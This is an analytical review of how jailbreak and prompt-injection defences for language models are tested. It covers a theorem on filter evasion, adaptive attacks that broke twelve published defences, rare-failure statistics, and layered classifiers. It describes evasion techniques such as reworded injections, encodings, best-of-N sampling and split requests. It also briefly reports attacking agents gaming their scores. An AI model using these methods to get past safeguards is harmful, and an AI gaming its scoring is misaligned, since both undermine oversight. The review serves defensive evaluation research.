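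The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts that make it give harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt reads like an innocent one, but the pattern of its word choices conceals an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but the filter does not. Since the model gets the key from the puzzle, it doesn't need to share a secret with the user beforehand.

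The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the proof uses them to make the puzzle look like random data. The classic puzzle also depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes, as does RSA, a widely used encryption method. Newer puzzles rely on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about mathematical lattices.

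*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a 2 December statement by US agencies that recent discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate, widespread threat. A day later, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) noted that, despite rumours, no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA. A fast method for finding the primes would let a filter take the shortcut, defeating the classic puzzle.

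CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. These findings therefore give no reason to think that a filter on ordinary hardware could solve the lattice-based puzzles quickly.

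The theorem's main limitation is that it shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues construct a model with a special routine for recovering and solving puzzles, but do not show that any commercial model has one. They reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model has to prepare for every possible model. This is a good argument against relying on a low-compute, general-purpose filter for unexamined models. It does not justify their broader conclusion that external filters cannot make any model safe, because a developer can design a filter for one known model. The input-filter theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model.

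Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about filters that read the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to construct when the harm is obvious from the text, as in plain instructions for building a weapon. Many deployed systems check answers as well as prompts.

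Their experiments are weaker support than the proofs. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two open filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% after simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% after encoding. But Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, which makes it larger than two of the three models it was protecting. Its failures therefore can't all be due to having less computing power than the model. A more likely explanation is that its training data lacked encoded text.

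### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

All of these theorems concern the worst case, and their hard examples are networks deliberately built to be hard. Training on photographs is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a difficult formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large practical instances. Similarly, current tools verify the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in seconds.

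Researchers who prove hardness results accept much of this. Froese and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical and note that extra structure can make a problem easy. For example, if a network's output is a convex function of its input, one measure of how sharply that output can change is computable in polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi cite a similar result for a simple family of classifiers based on quadratic polynomials, where a polynomial-time algorithm either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example.

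Marro and Lombardi still think the worst case is informative, because neural networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas and because robustness is a "for all" property whatever the network looks like. They add that the same asymmetry matters in practice in a neighbouring field, where formulas with both "exists" and "for all" are much harder to solve than ordinary satisfiability problems. They also point to the many published defences that later attacks have broken.

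The comparison with formulas is reasonable, but the broken defences are weak evidence, because poor testing would produce the same record. Marro and Lombardi list other advantages for attackers that could also explain that record. Attackers can study a finished model before they act and concentrate on one input at a time, while defenders have to protect many inputs without giving up much accuracy. A theorem about typical trained networks would be more convincing, but it would need assumptions about the training data, and Marro and Lombardi say such proofs are still very difficult except in special cases.

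Computational hardness can also help the defender. Marro and Lombardi describe a 2020 result in which every input must carry a valid cryptographic signature. Attackers limited to polynomial time then cannot fool the model, because they would have to forge a signature.

The defender also chooses which network to build, and can avoid those that are hard to verify. A 1-Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt gives up some accuracy, but gets its certificate from a single forward pass. The certificate may be smaller than the network's true robust region, and computing the exact region can still be hard, so this is consistent with NP-hardness.

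## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail against adaptive attackers?

Developers who can't prove that a defence works have to test it by attacking it. In a *static* test, they send it a fixed list of known attacks, usually from a public benchmark. In a *generic* test, they run a standard search algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. An *adaptive* test, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), starts only after the defence is fully specified, and the attacker may do anything the threat model allows. If the developers then change the defence, they have to repeat the test on the new version.

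A defence can pass a static test by learning what the test's attacks look like. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a small classifier that deletes suspicious sentences from material before an agent reads it. The fixed attack in the AgentDojo benchmark is a blunt order addressed to the AI assistant. It succeeded 58.6% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent and never with PIGuard in place. When another language model rewrote the injections so that they no longer read like orders, 28% succeeded against PIGuard.

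A low attack success rate on a static test may also have nothing to do with the defence. The same fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would have looked effective.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Generic tests can mislead because a standard attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. A gradient attack on an image classifier moves each pixel in the direction that most increases the error. If a defence first rounds every pixel to one of sixteen levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

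Athalye and colleagues called such obstacles obfuscated gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that they found them in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and bypassed all seven. They also recommended counting an image as broken if any attack works on it. If two attacks break different halves of the images, each scores 50% on its own, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

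Designers of defences then began to run their own adaptive tests, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose designers had attempted such tests. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Twelve defences for language models

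By 2025, most designers of defences for language models had gone back to static and generic tests. That is the complaint of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They took 12 published defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work, from four families:

- gradient search, in this case GCG
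- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the defended system's reactions
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest

The defences also fall into four types. Prompting defences add instructions or repeat the user's request. Training defences fine-tune the model on known attacks. Filters screen the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check, such as testing whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text.

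Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates for AgentDojo's fixed attack and for the strongest automated attack, with the median number of queries before the first success. The study tested the defences that have a fixed-attack rate on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent for all except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model based on Llama 3.3 70B. It tested those marked with a dash on other benchmarks.

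| Type | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% | – |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | – |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% | – |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
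| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | over 80% | – |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

(Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.)

The training defences failed because they had learned from a fixed collection of attacks, a problem already familiar from image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given real robustness only when developers kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

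The defences added little to the number of queries a successful attack needed. Spotlighting raised the median from 13 queries to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effect of the stronger defences.

The results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Spotlighting's 28-point fall across 80 scenarios is hard to attribute to the choice of scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Part of the fall could be luck in the search, which they ran once per scenario and describe as highly variable. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test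 this.

They also argue that a defence cannot count as robust if any one of their attacks defeats it. That is right if the defence is claimed to work on every input, but a defence that fails this test may still increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one contest scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it, or about one in nine and one in 250. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Contestants differ in skill and effort, so both comparisons are imprecise.

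### What a good evaluation costs

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge, and the contestants beat all 40. The prize money understates the value of their labour. If 500 people spent five hours each, the prizes paid them an average of $8 an hour.

People and evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the search was run only once. The best individual succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people who attempted all 29. So only a large group with varied ideas had a clear advantage over the search, and such a group is the hardest resource for a small research team to buy.

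Computation costs less. GCG makes 256,000 queries per suffix, 512 in each of 500 steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 100-token inputs, these queries take about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs, which costs just over a dollar at the processor speed and rental price used in earlier examples. But Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used GCG against only one defence, RPO.

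Evolutionary search needs at most 800 queries, 320 times fewer, though each query runs an agent through a whole task. The study tested four models in 80 scenarios, with each of seven defences and with none, for a total of 2,560 searches and at most about 2 million queries. If each query cost one cent, all the searches would cost up to about $20,000, as much as the contest's prizes.

Someone also has to check the attacks that are scored as successful, because automatic scoring can be exploited. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore verified all their attacks by hand.

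### Why the attackers had no fixed budget

Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit the attacker's computing power. They say they were studying whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume an attacker with ample resources, so that the result reflects the defence and not the limits of the tester. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But they distinguish computation beyond any existing technology from a few days of processor time, and would not consider a defence secure on these grounds if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

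This is a good reason when the defender claims robustness. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know how much a defence adds to an attacker's costs or, for production safeguards, whether the attempts would attract attention. The study's query counts provide some of this information. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so many of the successes did not need a large budget.

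Other researchers use "adaptive" for much smaller efforts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker ten rounds of queries. AutoDojo allows six rounds of rewriting, and the attacker learns only how often each version succeeded. In those six rounds, 28% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash got past the PIGuard filter. Nasr and colleagues, with up to 800 queries and access to the filter's confidence scores, got 49% to 71% past it, depending on the model. The models and tasks differ, so the attacker's budget explains only part of the difference. In AutoDojo's comparison, going from two rounds to twelve raised success against PIGuard only from 26.0% to 30.8%.

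Some of an adaptive attacker's success comes from repeated attempts rather than from adapting to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against four defences rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could try again. On one of the two models tested, most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw the responses.

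The study of 12 defences was also limited in scope. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection. It mostly tested the defences one at a time. Its closest test to a layered system placed MetaSecAlign behind PIGuard, and the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios with a median of 93 queries, compared with 100% and 14 queries for the undefended Llama model.

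It left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on them are bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL, on five models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any model, no higher than the maximum for the fixed attack. But CaMeL's restrictions also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 67% to 26%. A small preliminary test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) had a similar result. Attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after it.

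### Can AI agents do the work?

The most laborious part of an adaptive test is working out how an unfamiliar defence stops attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could do this for 75 image-classifier defences, 51 from published research code and 24 from a teaching course. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its changes to the images cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

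In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. The cheapest agent broke 6 of the 51 and spent about $4 for each one, far less than an expert earns in an hour.

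In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a few months later, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences. All the agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching examples. These models are now well over a year old, so current agents would probably break more.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that design the attack algorithm itself. Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 published gradient attacks and similar methods, their results and a scoring program. It proposed a variant, tested it and used the result to plan the next one. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 48% of 40 new harmful requests past it, and Claude's best method got 80% past it.

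The search for that method took little compute. A hundred experiments at 10^15 FLOPs each total 10^17 FLOPs, less than the 3 × 10^17 that the finished attack could use on a single request, although this excludes the compute needed to run the agent. People still had to supervise the agent. In one run it ran out of legitimate ideas and began to game the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than allowed.

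Another of the agent's methods succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. The agent had developed it on three unrelated models, so it was a very strong generic attack rather than one designed around the defence. *Claudini* therefore only partly contradicts what Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020. Agents have automated the improvement of attack algorithms, mostly by recombining published ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. *AutoRISE* (2026) extends the approach to attacks in ordinary language, using a coding agent that rewrites the whole red-teaming program.

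*Claudini* proposes that withstanding such automated research should be the minimum for any credible claim of robustness. The low price makes that reasonable, at least for defences whose designers can give the agent access to the model's internals. A defence that meets this minimum could still be broken by people, who use a wider range of methods than searching for suffixes.

Some designers now run adaptive tests on their own defences. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, allows attackers up to 200 agent runs per task. One attack was written by hand to target the defence but never revised based on its results, and it did worse than the benchmark's ordinary fixed attack. The paper tested rival defences only against attacks optimised for RATION, and acknowledges that this may understate their vulnerability.

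## How much assurance can a defender buy with failed attacks?

When every attack in a test fails, the tester can still calculate how often such attacks might succeed. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester looks for the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

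(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n. By this *rule of three*, after n failures and no successes, the success rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. FAR.AI used this rule for its cost floor of $14,200 for the models it could not break. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider "five nines" reliability (99.999%) essential in critical applications. To show it, a tester needs about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure.

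Some evaluations instead report a success rate of 0% with no margin of error. One cause is the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the observed results. If those results contain no success, no redraw can contain one, so the estimated range is 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives the exact upper limit for such a result as 3.6%. That figure corresponds to 100 failed attempts and a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three.

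### The price of covering repeated attempts

If one attempt in a million succeeds, an attacker needs a million attempts on average to succeed once. A defender needs about three million failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than that, which is only three times as many attempts. But if the success rate is one in a million, an attacker who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

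A defender who expects M attempts in total needs to limit the chance that any of them succeeds. That chance is at most M × p, which the rule of three limits to 3M/n. Keeping it below a chosen risk e therefore takes

n = 3M/e

clean tests. The table uses a risk of 1% and an assumed price of $0.0005 per attempt for both sides.

| Attacker's attempts | Attacker's cost | Clean tests needed | Defender's cost |
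|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.50 | 300,000 | $150 |
| 100,000 | $50 | 30 million | $15,000 |
| 10 million | $5,000 | 3 billion | $1.5 million |

The defender pays 3/e times as much as the attacker, or 300 times at a risk of 1%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

To pass such a test reliably, a model has to be much safer than the test can show. Three billion attacks without a success put an upper limit of one in a billion on the attack success rate, but a model with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its rate would have to be about one in 60 billion. A single success during testing would raise the limit on the attacker's chance only from 1% to about 1.6%. But the developer would presumably fix the vulnerability, and the earlier tests would then apply to a model that no longer exists.

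### When the attacker's prompts differ from the tests

The calculation also assumes that the defender draws tests the same way the attacker draws attempts. Suppose no prompt is more than r times as likely to come from the attacker as from the defender's tests. The attacker's success rate is then at most r times the success rate in the tests, and the defender needs 3rM/e tests. If the attacker uses a technique that the tests never include, r is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

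Ordinary rewording can greatly change how often a model answers a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often small open models answered them harmfully. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to the original wording an estimated five times in a trillion, and to the worst paraphrase an estimated 1.5 times in a thousand. Three billion tests of the original wording would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, while someone using the paraphrase would need fewer than 700 attempts on average to get one. Estimates as small as five in a trillion are very uncertain, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates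 produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

Adaptive attackers, like those who broke the twelve published defences, also learn from their failures. Their chance of success per attempt can rise during the attack, so a fixed p no longer limits the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

Dependence between tests causes a different problem. Suppose the defender builds three billion tests from 1,000 templates, and each template either always works or never does. If every test fails, the defender has only as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests would provide. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of templates from the same source could still work, and an attacker who kept drawing new ones might need only about 330 to find one that works.

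### Predicting success after more attempts

Researchers have looked for ways to predict rare successes from smaller tests. Much of this work concerns best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced. The attacker sends random variations of a request, for example with scrambled letters, until one works. With up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 78% of them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

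−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b differ from model to model. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts with text, or 7,200 with images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. Where the final success rate was high, the predictions were consistently too low.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar law from differences in how hard requests are to break. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that the request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. But θ varies from request to request. If it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the average share of unbroken requests falls roughly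 as N^(−α), where α is small if many requests are very hard to break. With an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% as many requests unbroken, so if 60% of requests survive 100 attempts, 24% survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

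Their model may not fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many never broke in 100, and a single Beta distribution can't represent this pattern. The paper therefore adds a share of requests that never break. Long-range predictions depend heavily on this share, because without it the model predicts that every request eventually breaks. But 100 failed attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

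*Escaping Alignment* (2026) also finds that success does not follow a clean power law. It suggests that a reported switch to exponential growth at large N is due to the limited size of the test sets. That is plausible, since any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that request remains, the chance that it has withstood every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

### Making rare failures common

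Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by making it common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts, and an altered version gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version counts as 1/100,000 of a success. A thousand samples contain about 100 of these answers, so the estimate is 100 × (1/100,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

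In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) altered the inputs instead of the model. They studied how often random inputs made tiny language models choose a particular next token. They used 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input to select tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure.

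Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to the rare event, which does not require an input that makes the model fail. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods of this kind because the input space may be too large to search thoroughly. A 2026 successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, finds that Wu and Hilton's version introduces bias by treating uncorrelated parts of the activity as independent.

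Several newer methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure:

- Angell and colleagues steer the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. They need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and can estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.
- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the model with a less safe variant and extrapolate back. The saving in the title is for a model with 4 billion parameters.
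- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and spend more samples on partial answers that look likely to end in a failure.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to fail more often. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

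For events rarer than one in ten million, Yang and colleagues report an average saving of more than 800 times in their most easily checked tests. The same saving would cut the cost of the three billion tests in the earlier example from $1.5 million to about $1,900. But the smaller model's estimates for such events, from 128 samples each, had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. If the defender's estimate were 16 times too low, an attacker thought to have a 1% chance of success would have about a 15% chance.

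Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how such an error can arise. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write more secure code. They typically found no failures in 2,000 samples each from the original and fine-tuned versions, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. ALE reverses the change fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and continues in that direction until failures are common. It then labels about 1,000 samples, estimates how quickly the failure rate is changing, and extrapolates back to the failure rates of the two versions.

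ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, for rates down to about one in 100,000. Importance sampling on the same samples did much worse when the altered model rarely produced the kinds of failure that the real model did. One of its estimates was too low by a factor of 77, while ALE's worst underestimate was off by a factor of about eight. A tester can't easily detect that kinds of failure are missing, because checking for them requires the large direct test these methods are meant to avoid.

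### From a test set to deployment

An attacker can change the prompt as well as repeat it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. It measures the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful output, takes the ten highest values and extrapolates from them using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 34% of its forecasts of the worst prompt were too low. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole answers but misses other harmful wordings.

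Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt and that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the Jones method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate. Prompts that use a new jailbreak technique could be such a group. If one prompt in 10,000 uses the technique, a test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a deployment with 90,000 prompts almost certainly includes it.

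Developers can make a test resemble deployment by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, and were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the test environment did not match the real product. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. That threshold is useful for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who succeeded at that rate would still succeed about 300 times in ten million attempts.

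Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study models that testers can reach only through prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution and approach the rare event in stages. For example, if each of six stages keeps the most extreme tenth of cases, the last group represents one case in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it measured very long or repetitive answers, not harmful ones. The results varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use.

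### When the judge is wrong

These calculations also depend on the judge recognising every successful attack. If it catches only a share s of successes, n tests with no detected success put an upper bound of 3/(s × n) on the success rate. FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successes, so s was 0.764. With such graders, the defender would need 3.9 billion tests instead of three billion, at a cost of almost $2 million.

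This correction works only if the judge misses successes at random. If it never recognises harmful answers in a certain code or language, those answers could be common and the test would still count none of them. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since it estimates only the rate of answers that the judge labels harmful.

False alarms add labour because someone has to read each one. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms in three billion tests. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand. They found that the success rate for some models had only seemed to level off as attempts increased, because the search had stopped at false alarms on some requests. Those requests then counted as failures, although further attempts might have succeeded.

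## How far do layered safeguards raise the price of an attack?

A company can't prove that its language model has no jailbreaks, and it can't run enough tests to show that they are as rare as it would like. The leading developers therefore try to make jailbreaks slow to find, expensive to use and easy to notice. They layer several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

### What a deployed system contains

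The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes layered safeguards of this kind. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. While the two larger versions of GPT-5.6 write an answer, *activation classifiers* monitor the model's internal calculations for patterns that suggest harmful content. If they find any, the system stops showing the answer until a separate check decides whether it is harmful. Other automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and OpenAI can ban the accounts behind them. When testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the vulnerability and tests again.

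| Layer | What it costs the defender | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training, and some harmless requests refused | Finding a wording that the training missed |
| Input and output classifiers | Computation on every message, and false alarms | Fooling another model with the same wording |
| Probes on internal activations | Very little computation | Hiding the harm from a program that reads the model's own calculations |
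| Account bans | Monitoring, investigation and some wrongly banned customers | New accounts, and the risk of being identified |
| Patching | Continuous red teaming and retraining | Searching again |

A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different inputs from the first. On OpenAI's test prompts about severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, gave an unsafe answer 5.7% of the time without its other safeguards. If a classifier missed a random 6% of those answers, unsafe answers would reach the user on about 0.3% of the prompts. If it missed exactly the prompts that the model answered unsafely, it would add no protection. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make such overlaps less likely, though an adaptive attacker will look for those that remain.

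### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such filters. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model turn it into training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token and can cut it off partway.

In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype over two months. They had to use a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody managed it, even when the answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype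 also refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

A later version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. The success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the jailbreaks were designed to get past classifiers, but the set of attacks was fixed.

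In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

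The 3,700 hours are the whole group's combined effort, about 11 hours per person, and don't measure how long a universal jailbreak takes. Anyone who copied the winning approach would need far less time. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not ban people who repeatedly set them off.

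### Cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successors. Attackers had got past the earlier version by splitting requests into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only next to the question. Such attacks also reduce the model's accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

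The new *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised attacks easier to detect but takes 50% more computation. The next version screens everything with a smaller classifier and passes only the tenth it flags to a larger one. The production version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

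The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4, after 27 hours on average |
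| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | None in the paid programme |
| Production | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | None |

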